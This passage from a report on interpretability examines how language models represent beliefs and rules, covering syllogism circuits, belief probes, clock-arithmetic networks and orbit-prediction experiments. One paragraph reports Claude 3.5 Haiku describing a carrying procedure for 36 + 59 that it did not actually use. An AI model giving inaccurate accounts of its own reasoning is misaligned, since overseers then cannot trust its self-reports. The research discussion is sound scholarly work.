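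The circuit carried over only partly to real words. It was still necessary and sufficient for true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." For false premises, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond," it was necessary but not sufficient. Kim and colleagues then replaced the subject of the argument, such as "men", which shouldn't affect the choice between "mortal" and "humans". The change made almost no difference with letters, but with words it reduced the model's preference for the right answer by an average of three times its original size, though this varied a great deal. The researchers think other heads, which carry knowledge about the world, interfere with the circuit.

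The circuit wasn't a general procedure for syllogisms either. Of the 15 valid forms tested, the model chose the right term at least 60% of the time on only four, none of which involves a negation. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four. On one form with a negative premise, the model was right only 4% of the time, and the circuit was neither necessary nor sufficient. Llama 3.2 1B and two mid-sized Pythia models showed a compatible pattern of suppression. In Qwen 2.5 models, the suppression occurred at a different point in the sentence, and the smallest models had no stable pattern.

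Suppressing a repeated term may not be a rule of inference. Chan and colleagues list this study among those that looked only at base models, and object that such models are trained to produce likely text rather than valid conclusions. Their word-matching recipe for the prompts about Ann's lunch gives both valid and invalid conclusions. It combines two circuits that other researchers had already found, one of which suppresses a repeated name.

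The syllogism circuit may have the same weakness, since all 15 forms were valid. A good test would be to have the model complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are". A mechanism that suppressed any repeated term would choose C, which doesn't follow from the premises, whereas valid reasoning could only give B again. If the same circuit produced C, it would look like part of a patchwork that happens to work for some valid forms.

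### Circuits in written reasoning

More recent work studies models that follow instructions and write out their steps. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) gave models lists of facts and numbered "rules", such as "if A, then D". (In this report's terms, these "rules" are premises, and the rule of inference is whatever the model uses to apply them.) At each step, the model had to choose a fact, decide whether it needed another, and choose an "if" sentence to apply. Its choices were least certain at these points.

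They then made pairs of prompts that differed only in details that should determine one of these decisions, such as a fact or the conditions in two of the "if" sentences, and patched activations between them. For each of the three decisions, about 3% of the attention heads were enough to restore most of the original behaviour. The heads that processed the facts and "if" sentences were in earlier layers, and this processing was spread more widely. So the model partly separates taking in premises from deciding what to do with them.

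Disabling the decision heads badly hurt performance on two standard tests of deduction, while disabling the same number of random heads had little effect. The damaged models could still write steps in the right format, so well-formed reasoning isn't evidence that these heads are working. Performance on a test of general knowledge also fell somewhat, by an amount that varied between models. The heads are particularly important for deduction but have other uses too, and changing them could change which facts the model can recall.

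A model may also have more than one way to reach an answer. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) examined models that reason about images. Disabling three attention heads in Gemma-4-26B reduced the accuracy of its immediate answers to chance, but the model still got everything right when it reasoned in words first. A tester who finds a circuit behind a model's immediate answers therefore can't assume that the model uses the same circuit when it reasons in words first.

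### When to call an internal state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling something in a model's activations a belief, all of which come in degrees:

- **Accuracy.** It should be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** It should change in the right way with "not", "and" and "or", and stay the same when we rephrase a sentence.
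- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it should work on different subjects.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it to decide what to write.

In their example of use, a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If we push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that belief.

The conditions work best together. Accuracy alone did not rule out the probes that failed on negations. Coherence alone is also too easy to satisfy, because "most Westerners believe this" can behave much like "this is true". Uniformity is the condition current models seem least likely to meet in full. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites 2025 research in which truth probes worked on similar tasks but failed on very different ones. A truth probe trained on geography might therefore fail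 on a belief about valves.

Herrmann and Levinstein think a tester can apply the accuracy condition and still look for false premises, which is often the goal. They say we should first find a representation that is right about settled questions, then use it to look for mistakes. They compare this with Davidson's principle of charity.

These conditions were written for beliefs, but we can adapt some of them to rules. A rule should apply across subjects (uniformity), and disabling it should change the conclusions the model draws (use). The accuracy condition doesn't apply, because affirming the consequent would still be a rule if a model consistently followed it. Kim's circuit does well on use when the arguments are made of letters, but poorly on uniformity when they contain meaningful words.

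Chalmers has the more ambitious goal of reading a system's attitudes to particular claims from its mechanisms. Finding the concepts "alarm" and "sounding" wouldn't be enough, because the model might represent that the alarm is not sounding, suppose for the sake of argument that it is, or have its sounding as a goal. Chalmers proposes a "thought log" that would record such attitudes over time and ideally link each one to the earlier ones that led to it.

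In the valve example, a log with those links could do much to show whether the model relied on a hidden premise or a different rule of inference. A hidden premise would appear as an entry linked to the conclusion. To find a rule of inference, a tester would need many logs, because the rule would appear only as a pattern in the links, where the model takes the same step from the same form of claim on many subjects.

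Nobody can produce such a log yet. Chalmers notes that ordinary probes test for one chosen claim at a time, so they are poor at finding premises nobody has thought of. They also require researchers to know which training examples are true. Another method edits a single stored fact, for example by changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. The edited model then produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower". The edit had changed something narrower than the belief that the tower is in Rome.

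### The case for starting with behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that this approach is too fragile without careful study of what models do. They worry, among other things, that researchers find the concepts they look for. In the Othello research, describing squares as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white" gave very different results. Similarly, a probe for truth might instead detect what experts widely believe.

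Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. Accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. An operator might accept that an open valve means an alarm because checking is easy and a missed alarm is dangerous. This state could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions to a fair degree. Friedman and Duede argue that we can distinguish it from belief only by changing the circumstances. Acceptance should depend on what is at stake, while belief should depend on the evidence. If the operator stops assuming that an open valve means an alarm once false alarms become a serious burden, they probably only accepted the claim.

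Friedman and Duede compare this with research on electric fish. Biologists had studied how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that these signals were mainly for communication, while prey produced narrower ones. When the biologists then applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. For language models, the equivalent is to vary the prompts, instructions, tools and earlier conversation, and see what the models do.

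Herrmann and Levinstein have a reasonable reply, since they looked inside models because behaviour seemed to offer so little evidence. Language models don't care about bets in the way people do, and outsiders can examine their activations far more closely than a human brain. But that reply has weakened as models have become more capable, since Smolin and Wilder could predict many of a model's decisions from a single degree of belief. Friedman and Duede don't reject internal methods, but they argue that behavioural tests should come first. The results on content effects support them, because without the behavioural tests nobody would have known that the overlap between validity and plausibility mattered.

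### An order for the internal checks

The table uses the example of a model that infers the alarm from the open valve. If a model is proprietary, usually only its developer can run the middle four checks.

| Check | What to do for the valve | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a stable pattern in behaviour | Repeat the inference with other wordings, the bakery and invented words | A pattern in quick answers may disappear when the model reasons first |
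| 2. Train a probe | Look for the claim that the valve opens only when the alarm sounds, including negations and paraphrases | The probe may read a related property, or miss a claim that the model does use |
| 3. Steer | Push against the claim, and compare with a random push of the same size | The push may change the model's readiness to say "valid" or "yes" instead of its belief |
| 4. Check for side effects | See whether changing the claim affects the bakery, and whether disabling a suspected circuit affects recall of facts | The same components may do several jobs, so a side effect doesn't prove that claim and rule are one thing |
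| 5. Try another route | Repeat the changes while the model reasons in writing | The model may get round a disabled circuit |
| 6. Predict something new | Use the result to predict answers about valves the model hasn't yet seen | A correct prediction may fit several explanations unless the tester chose a case where they differ |

The third check should include some questions where the model has to answer "no" to express the same belief. For example, the tester can ask whether the alarm is sounding and, separately, whether it is silent. If the push changes the belief, the two answers should change in opposite directions. If it only makes the model more likely to say "yes", both answers will shift toward "yes", and the tester will have learned little about the valve.

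## When the internal procedure is unlike the human one

Researchers studying the inside of a network sometimes find that it reaches ordinary answers by steps no person would take. To decide whether it is following a different rule of inference, we need to separate what it computes from how it computes it. A function pairs each input with an output. An algorithm is a series of steps for getting from the input to the output, and many algorithms can compute the same function.

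On a 12-hour clock, for example, 7 + 8 makes 3. Someone can work this out by adding to get 15 and subtracting 12, or by counting eight hours on from seven. Someone else may have memorised all 144 sums. They will agree on every sum, so we can't tell from their answers which method they use.

A rule of inference specifies what follows from what, so the person who subtracts and the person who counts follow the same rule by different steps. Likewise, Frege's system and Gentzen's prove the same theorems of propositional logic in different ways. The person who memorised the sums has no general rule, but this becomes apparent only when the task changes. Given a 13-hour clock, the other two can make a small adjustment, while the memoriser must learn 169 new sums.

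A system can therefore use an unfamiliar algorithm and still follow familiar rules of inference. Knowing the algorithm can still help predict where the system will make mistakes and how it will handle new cases.

### Adding by rotation

The best-understood example is a small network that adds on a clock with 113 hours. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on 30% of the possible sums, then worked out its method from its weights and activations. On a 12-hour clock, the method would add 7 and 8 like this:

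1. Place each number on a circle, with 30° to the hour. This puts 7 at 210° and 8 at 240°. The network stores each position as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle.
2. Combine the coordinates to get those of the total angle:
   cos(210° + 240°) = cos 210° cos 240° − sin 210° sin 240° = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0
   sin(210° + 240°) = sin 210° cos 240° + cos 210° sin 240° = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1
   These are the coordinates of 90°, because 450° is a full turn plus 90°.
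3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(30° × (7 + 8 − *c*)). The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1. The highest score wins.

No step here subtracts 12, because going past the top of the circle has the same effect. With 113 hours, the right answer's neighbours would score over 0.99, too close to the right answer's own score to separate them reliably. The network therefore uses five circles with different spacings and adds up the scores. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are far apart on another, so only the right answer scores high on all five.

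When Nanda and colleagues removed the five spacings from the network, its performance fell to chance. Removing all the other spacings slightly improved it. These results are strong evidence that the network uses these circles to add.

At first, the network memorised its training sums and got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation had been developing gradually before the jump, while the network still relied on memory. A tester who used only the training sums would have seen correct answers throughout and missed the change from a memorised table to a general method.

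### Clocks, pizzas and the level of description

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method the clock and describes another, the pizza. A pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The point halfway between 7 and 8 lies inside the circle at 225°, and doubling that angle gives 450°, which is again 3 o'clock. For 1 + 2, the halfway point is at 45°, on the other side of the centre, and doubling gives 90°, which is also 3 o'clock. The halfway points for a given answer all lie on one line through the centre, and the lines for the different answers cut the circle into slices.

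The pizza method fails when the numbers are opposite each other on the circle, because the halfway point between them is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same halfway point as 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), the pizza score is the clock score multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, where *a* and *b* are the numbers and *w* is the angle between successive numbers. The score therefore shrinks as the numbers get further apart on the circle.

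Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network that added numbers modulo 59. With only one of its circles left, it got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely when the two numbers were certain distances apart. With three circles it got 91.4%, because each circle works at distances where the others fail. A network that they identified as using the clock method got 100% with three circles. The intact networks would be hard to tell apart by their answers, but their scores and errors differed when circles were removed.

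In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are two algorithms. They analysed hundreds of trained networks, along with two that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found the pizza's averaging in the supposed clocks as well. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. Both groups agree that the networks represent numbers as points on circles, but they disagree about how the networks combine them, even though they can inspect every weight of a tiny network that does one task.

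*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the variants all implement a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles a method based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a sum into smaller ones. For example, dividing 7 and 8 by 3 leaves remainders of 1 and 2, so their sum leaves 0. Dividing them by 4 leaves 3 and 0, so their sum leaves 3. The only hour on the clock that fits both results is 3. Similarly, each group of neurons in the networks narrows the answer to part of a circle, and together the groups pick out one number. Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" therefore depends partly on how much detail we include in describing them, much as the line between a rule and a premise depended on how we described an inference.

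A network can also look disorderly because researchers have described it in the wrong terms. Networks trained to multiply on a clock seemed to need a dense mixture of all the possible spacings, which suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that most of this disorder disappears if we first write the numbers as powers, because the network has turned multiplication into addition. For example, to multiply 11 by 9 in cycles of 13, we can write 11 as 2⁷ and 9 as 2⁸. The exponents add on a 12-hour clock, where 7 + 8 is 3, so the answer is 2³, or 8. (Ordinary multiplication gives 99, which is 8 more than seven thirteens.) So before calling a network a patchwork, we should check whether it has a simpler description.

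### How language models add

A language model has to add numbers of different sizes and do many other things with the same weights. In 2025, Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum at around 92, while another determines that the last digit must be 5, since the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. A review of the paper compares the last-digit components to a lookup table.

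This method is sound, though schools don't teach addition this way. If the estimate is within five of the true sum, only one number in range has the right last digit. People also memorise a table of final digits, but running the pathways in parallel, with no carrying, is unusual.

When asked how it got 95, Claude described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This description of its procedure was wrong. But "How did you get that?" can also be a request for a justification, and the school method does justify 95. Testing the procedure therefore requires other evidence, such as the model's mistakes. Forgetting to carry makes an answer exactly ten too low, and only when there was something to carry. A bad estimate could make the answer ten too high or too low on any sum. If a model outputs 96 for 32 + 54, forgetting to carry can't be the cause, because the sum has nothing to carry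 and the answer is ten too high.

A year earlier, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They found neurons that respond to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and make matching answers more likely. No neuron does the whole sum, but together they account for most of the correct answers. This finding fits the idea of a patchwork better than the rotating network does, and heuristics tuned to base 10 would help explain GPT-4's trouble with base 9. However, Anthropic's two pathways could also look like a loose collection of tricks if we examined them one neuron at a time.

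Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that compact principles and cruder heuristics can coexist in one model. They see grokking as the discovery of a compact principle that replaces memorised facts. On their view, a model may have no single way of reasoning, so we should ask which mechanism it uses for a particular task.

### Grue

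Learning from examples, unlike adding on a clock, doesn't have a right answer for every input, since a sequence like 2, 4, 8 can continue in more than one way. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who generalizes using "green" expects emeralds first examined in 2051 to be green, while someone who generalizes using "grue" expects them to be blue.

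These two people have the same evidence and both extend a past pattern, but they have different inductive biases. We can't tell them apart by their predictions about emeralds examined before 2050. With a learning system we don't have to wait, because we can choose what it sees, give it a few examples of something new and see how it continues the pattern.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

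In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build a test they call an inductive bias probe. It trains copies of the model on small new tasks and compares how they generalise, rather than reading a property from the model's activations as some other probes do.

A network with 109 million parameters was first trained on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. Its predictions were almost perfect on systems outside its training data, with an R² above 0.9999 out of a maximum of 1. The question was whether it had also learned anything like Newton's mechanics, in which what happens next depends on the state of the system, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

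The probe has four steps:

1. Make up a small set of examples whose answers depend only on the state. Vafa and colleagues used 100 examples at a time.
2. Train a copy of the network on them.
3. Record the copy's answers for many other orbits.
4. Repeat with new made-up tasks, here 100 in all, and check whether orbits in similar states consistently get similar answers.

No single copy has to be right, because many continuations fit 100 examples. But if the network reasons using the state, all its copies should treat orbits with nearly the same state alike. Instead, they often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

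In a more concrete test, Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on examples of the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. The network still predicted the force badly. The researchers then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. The search found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three left out the distance. When they applied the same search to a simple predictor with access to the true state, as a control, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

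They concluded that the network had built piecemeal heuristics and used a different law for each slice of data. The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they look. According to the paper's appendix, each sample was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and the same trained network made all the predictions. Random draws from one set shouldn't differ much in which laws apply to them. The variation may mean only that no short formula fits the predictions well, so the search returns a different poor one each time. The control shows that the search works on good predictions, but it doesn't show whether the results would be stable on bad ones.

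Vafa and colleagues' results on Othello reveal more about what a network learns instead. A transformer trained on game records chose a legal move 99.9% of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect, copies of it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The second score fell to 0.46 for different boards that allowed the same next moves. So the network tended to group boards by which moves were legal, which was all it had needed in training. This bias is fairly coherent, but it differs from the one the researchers were looking for. The training also helped with another task. The trained network learned to identify which colour had more tiles with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for a network that started from scratch.

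They also gave the orbit problem to three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the size of the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt labeled the force values "outcomes" without identifying them as forces. These models could all state Newton's law, so they may have lacked only the premise that it applied here. Telling them that the values were forces would test this.

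### What the follow-ups found

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the extra training destroyed what Vafa and colleagues were trying to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment, but left the network's weights unchanged and trained a simple linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The correlation was only 0.45 for a similar probe on the raw positions, so the network's processing had made the force easier to read. When they retrained the whole network to predict force, the correlation was 0.05. The star in the retraining data always had the same mass, and the network lost information about speed and distance as it adapted to that narrow set.

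This is a good reason not to conclude from Vafa's results that the network had no information about forces. But Internò and colleagues did not show that the network uses this information to predict orbits. The two groups are also asking different questions, since a network could hold the right information and still have the wrong inductive bias when it learns something new.

Part of the cause may simply be how Vafa and colleagues encoded position. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and at the start of training the network treated neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the network had learned only a rough map of space, which would make it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces. They trained new networks on continuous coordinates, added noise to make the networks robust, and varied how much of the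 past each network had access to.

A network given the last 100 positions represented the shape of the orbit almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). This resembles Kepler's approach, which is to fit an ellipse and continue along it. A network given only the last two positions represented the force better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9), which is closer to Newton's approach. The Keplerian network also predicted better over long stretches, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise.

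Two networks with similar training can predict the same orbits by different procedures, both of which people have used. One uses the planet's last two positions, and the other fits an ellipse to the last 100. We could tell them apart by giving the planet a sudden push. The first network would have the information it needs to follow the new orbit once both positions came from after the push. The second would make errors for much longer, because its 100 positions would still include some from the old orbit.

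Good performance often doesn't show which procedure a system used. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied agents that learn to control simple machines, such as a pendulum, partly by predicting what their actions will do. Some succeeded even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps, because other components compensated. Bad output is ambiguous too. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) points out that a video model can produce physically wrong footage even when it has learned the relevant law.

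### A strange law or no law

Slocum and colleagues implanted an inverse-cube law of gravity in a language model by training it on documents that stated the law, so the law was a premise. Suppose instead that a network trained on ordinary orbits consistently used this law for every planet and star, and that new copies trained on other ordinary data arrived at the same law. That would be good evidence of an unfamiliar inductive bias. Such a bias would be an inferential principle in the wide sense, but not a rule of deduction, since the network could apply the law with ordinary arithmetic.

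A different law for each region would suggest a patchwork instead. A few kinds of input should separate these possibilities:

- **Pairs that differ only in distance.** A consistent law gives the same ratio of forces whenever the distance doubles. In a patchwork, the ratio should change from region to region.
- **The same system in another form.** Rotating a solar system or listing its planets in a different order doesn't change the forces. A network with a general law should give the same sizes of force if it can read the new format, while one that relies on particular coordinates may not.
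- **Unfamiliar systems.** A strange law should fail in a predictable way on very large orbits or heavy stars, but a patchwork has nothing in particular to fall back on.
- **Repeated samples from one region.** If the recovered formulas vary as much within a region as between regions, the variation probably comes from the search for a formula. Vafa and colleagues' five samples can't rule this out.

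A failure confined to one system would point to a missing premise. Astronomers have also had to choose between adding a premise and changing a law. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they kept Newton's law and proposed an unseen planet, Neptune. The lasting explanation for a similar anomaly in Mercury's orbit was a new theory of gravity.

### Whether people are patchworks too

Someone could object that human reasoning would also fail these tests, and that if a patchwork of methods has no rules of inference, perhaps people have none either. People remember that 7 + 8 is 15, count on their fingers for other sums, and estimate when they are in a hurry. Ptolemy had no law of force either. He predicted the positions of the planets in the second century by adding up circular motions, which *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) compares to an early Fourier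 transform.

This objection is largely right about the orbit experiment. Vafa and colleagues compared their network with a predictor that had the true state, not with people. Someone who had never studied physics could watch planets for years and still be unable to say how gravity depends on distance, so failing to find Newton's law doesn't make a network's reasoning alien. Beckmann and Queloz do think that models differ from people in running many unlike mechanisms in parallel. But that is a difference in how the answer is produced, and people also use more than one method, as when they check both the size of a sum and its last digit.

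The distinction between a patchwork and a rule still holds despite this objection, because people can often do more than apply their shortcuts. Someone who glances at 36 + 59 and says 85 will usually correct the answer after working through the columns, and will trust that result over the first impression. This suggests that they have the rule and use the shortcut in its place. Some models behave the same way when they have room to reason, as DeepSeek V4 Flash did on modal logic.

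We can therefore test both people and models on problems where a shortcut and a general rule disagree. A tester could choose sums where a quick estimate tends to be wrong by ten, ask for an immediate answer, then ask for the working and a final answer. A reasoner that has the rule should correct most of its errors, and should still do so when the sums are done on a 13-hour clock, after a short explanation. If a model keeps its first answers where people revise theirs, that difference matters for inference, even if their first answers were similar.
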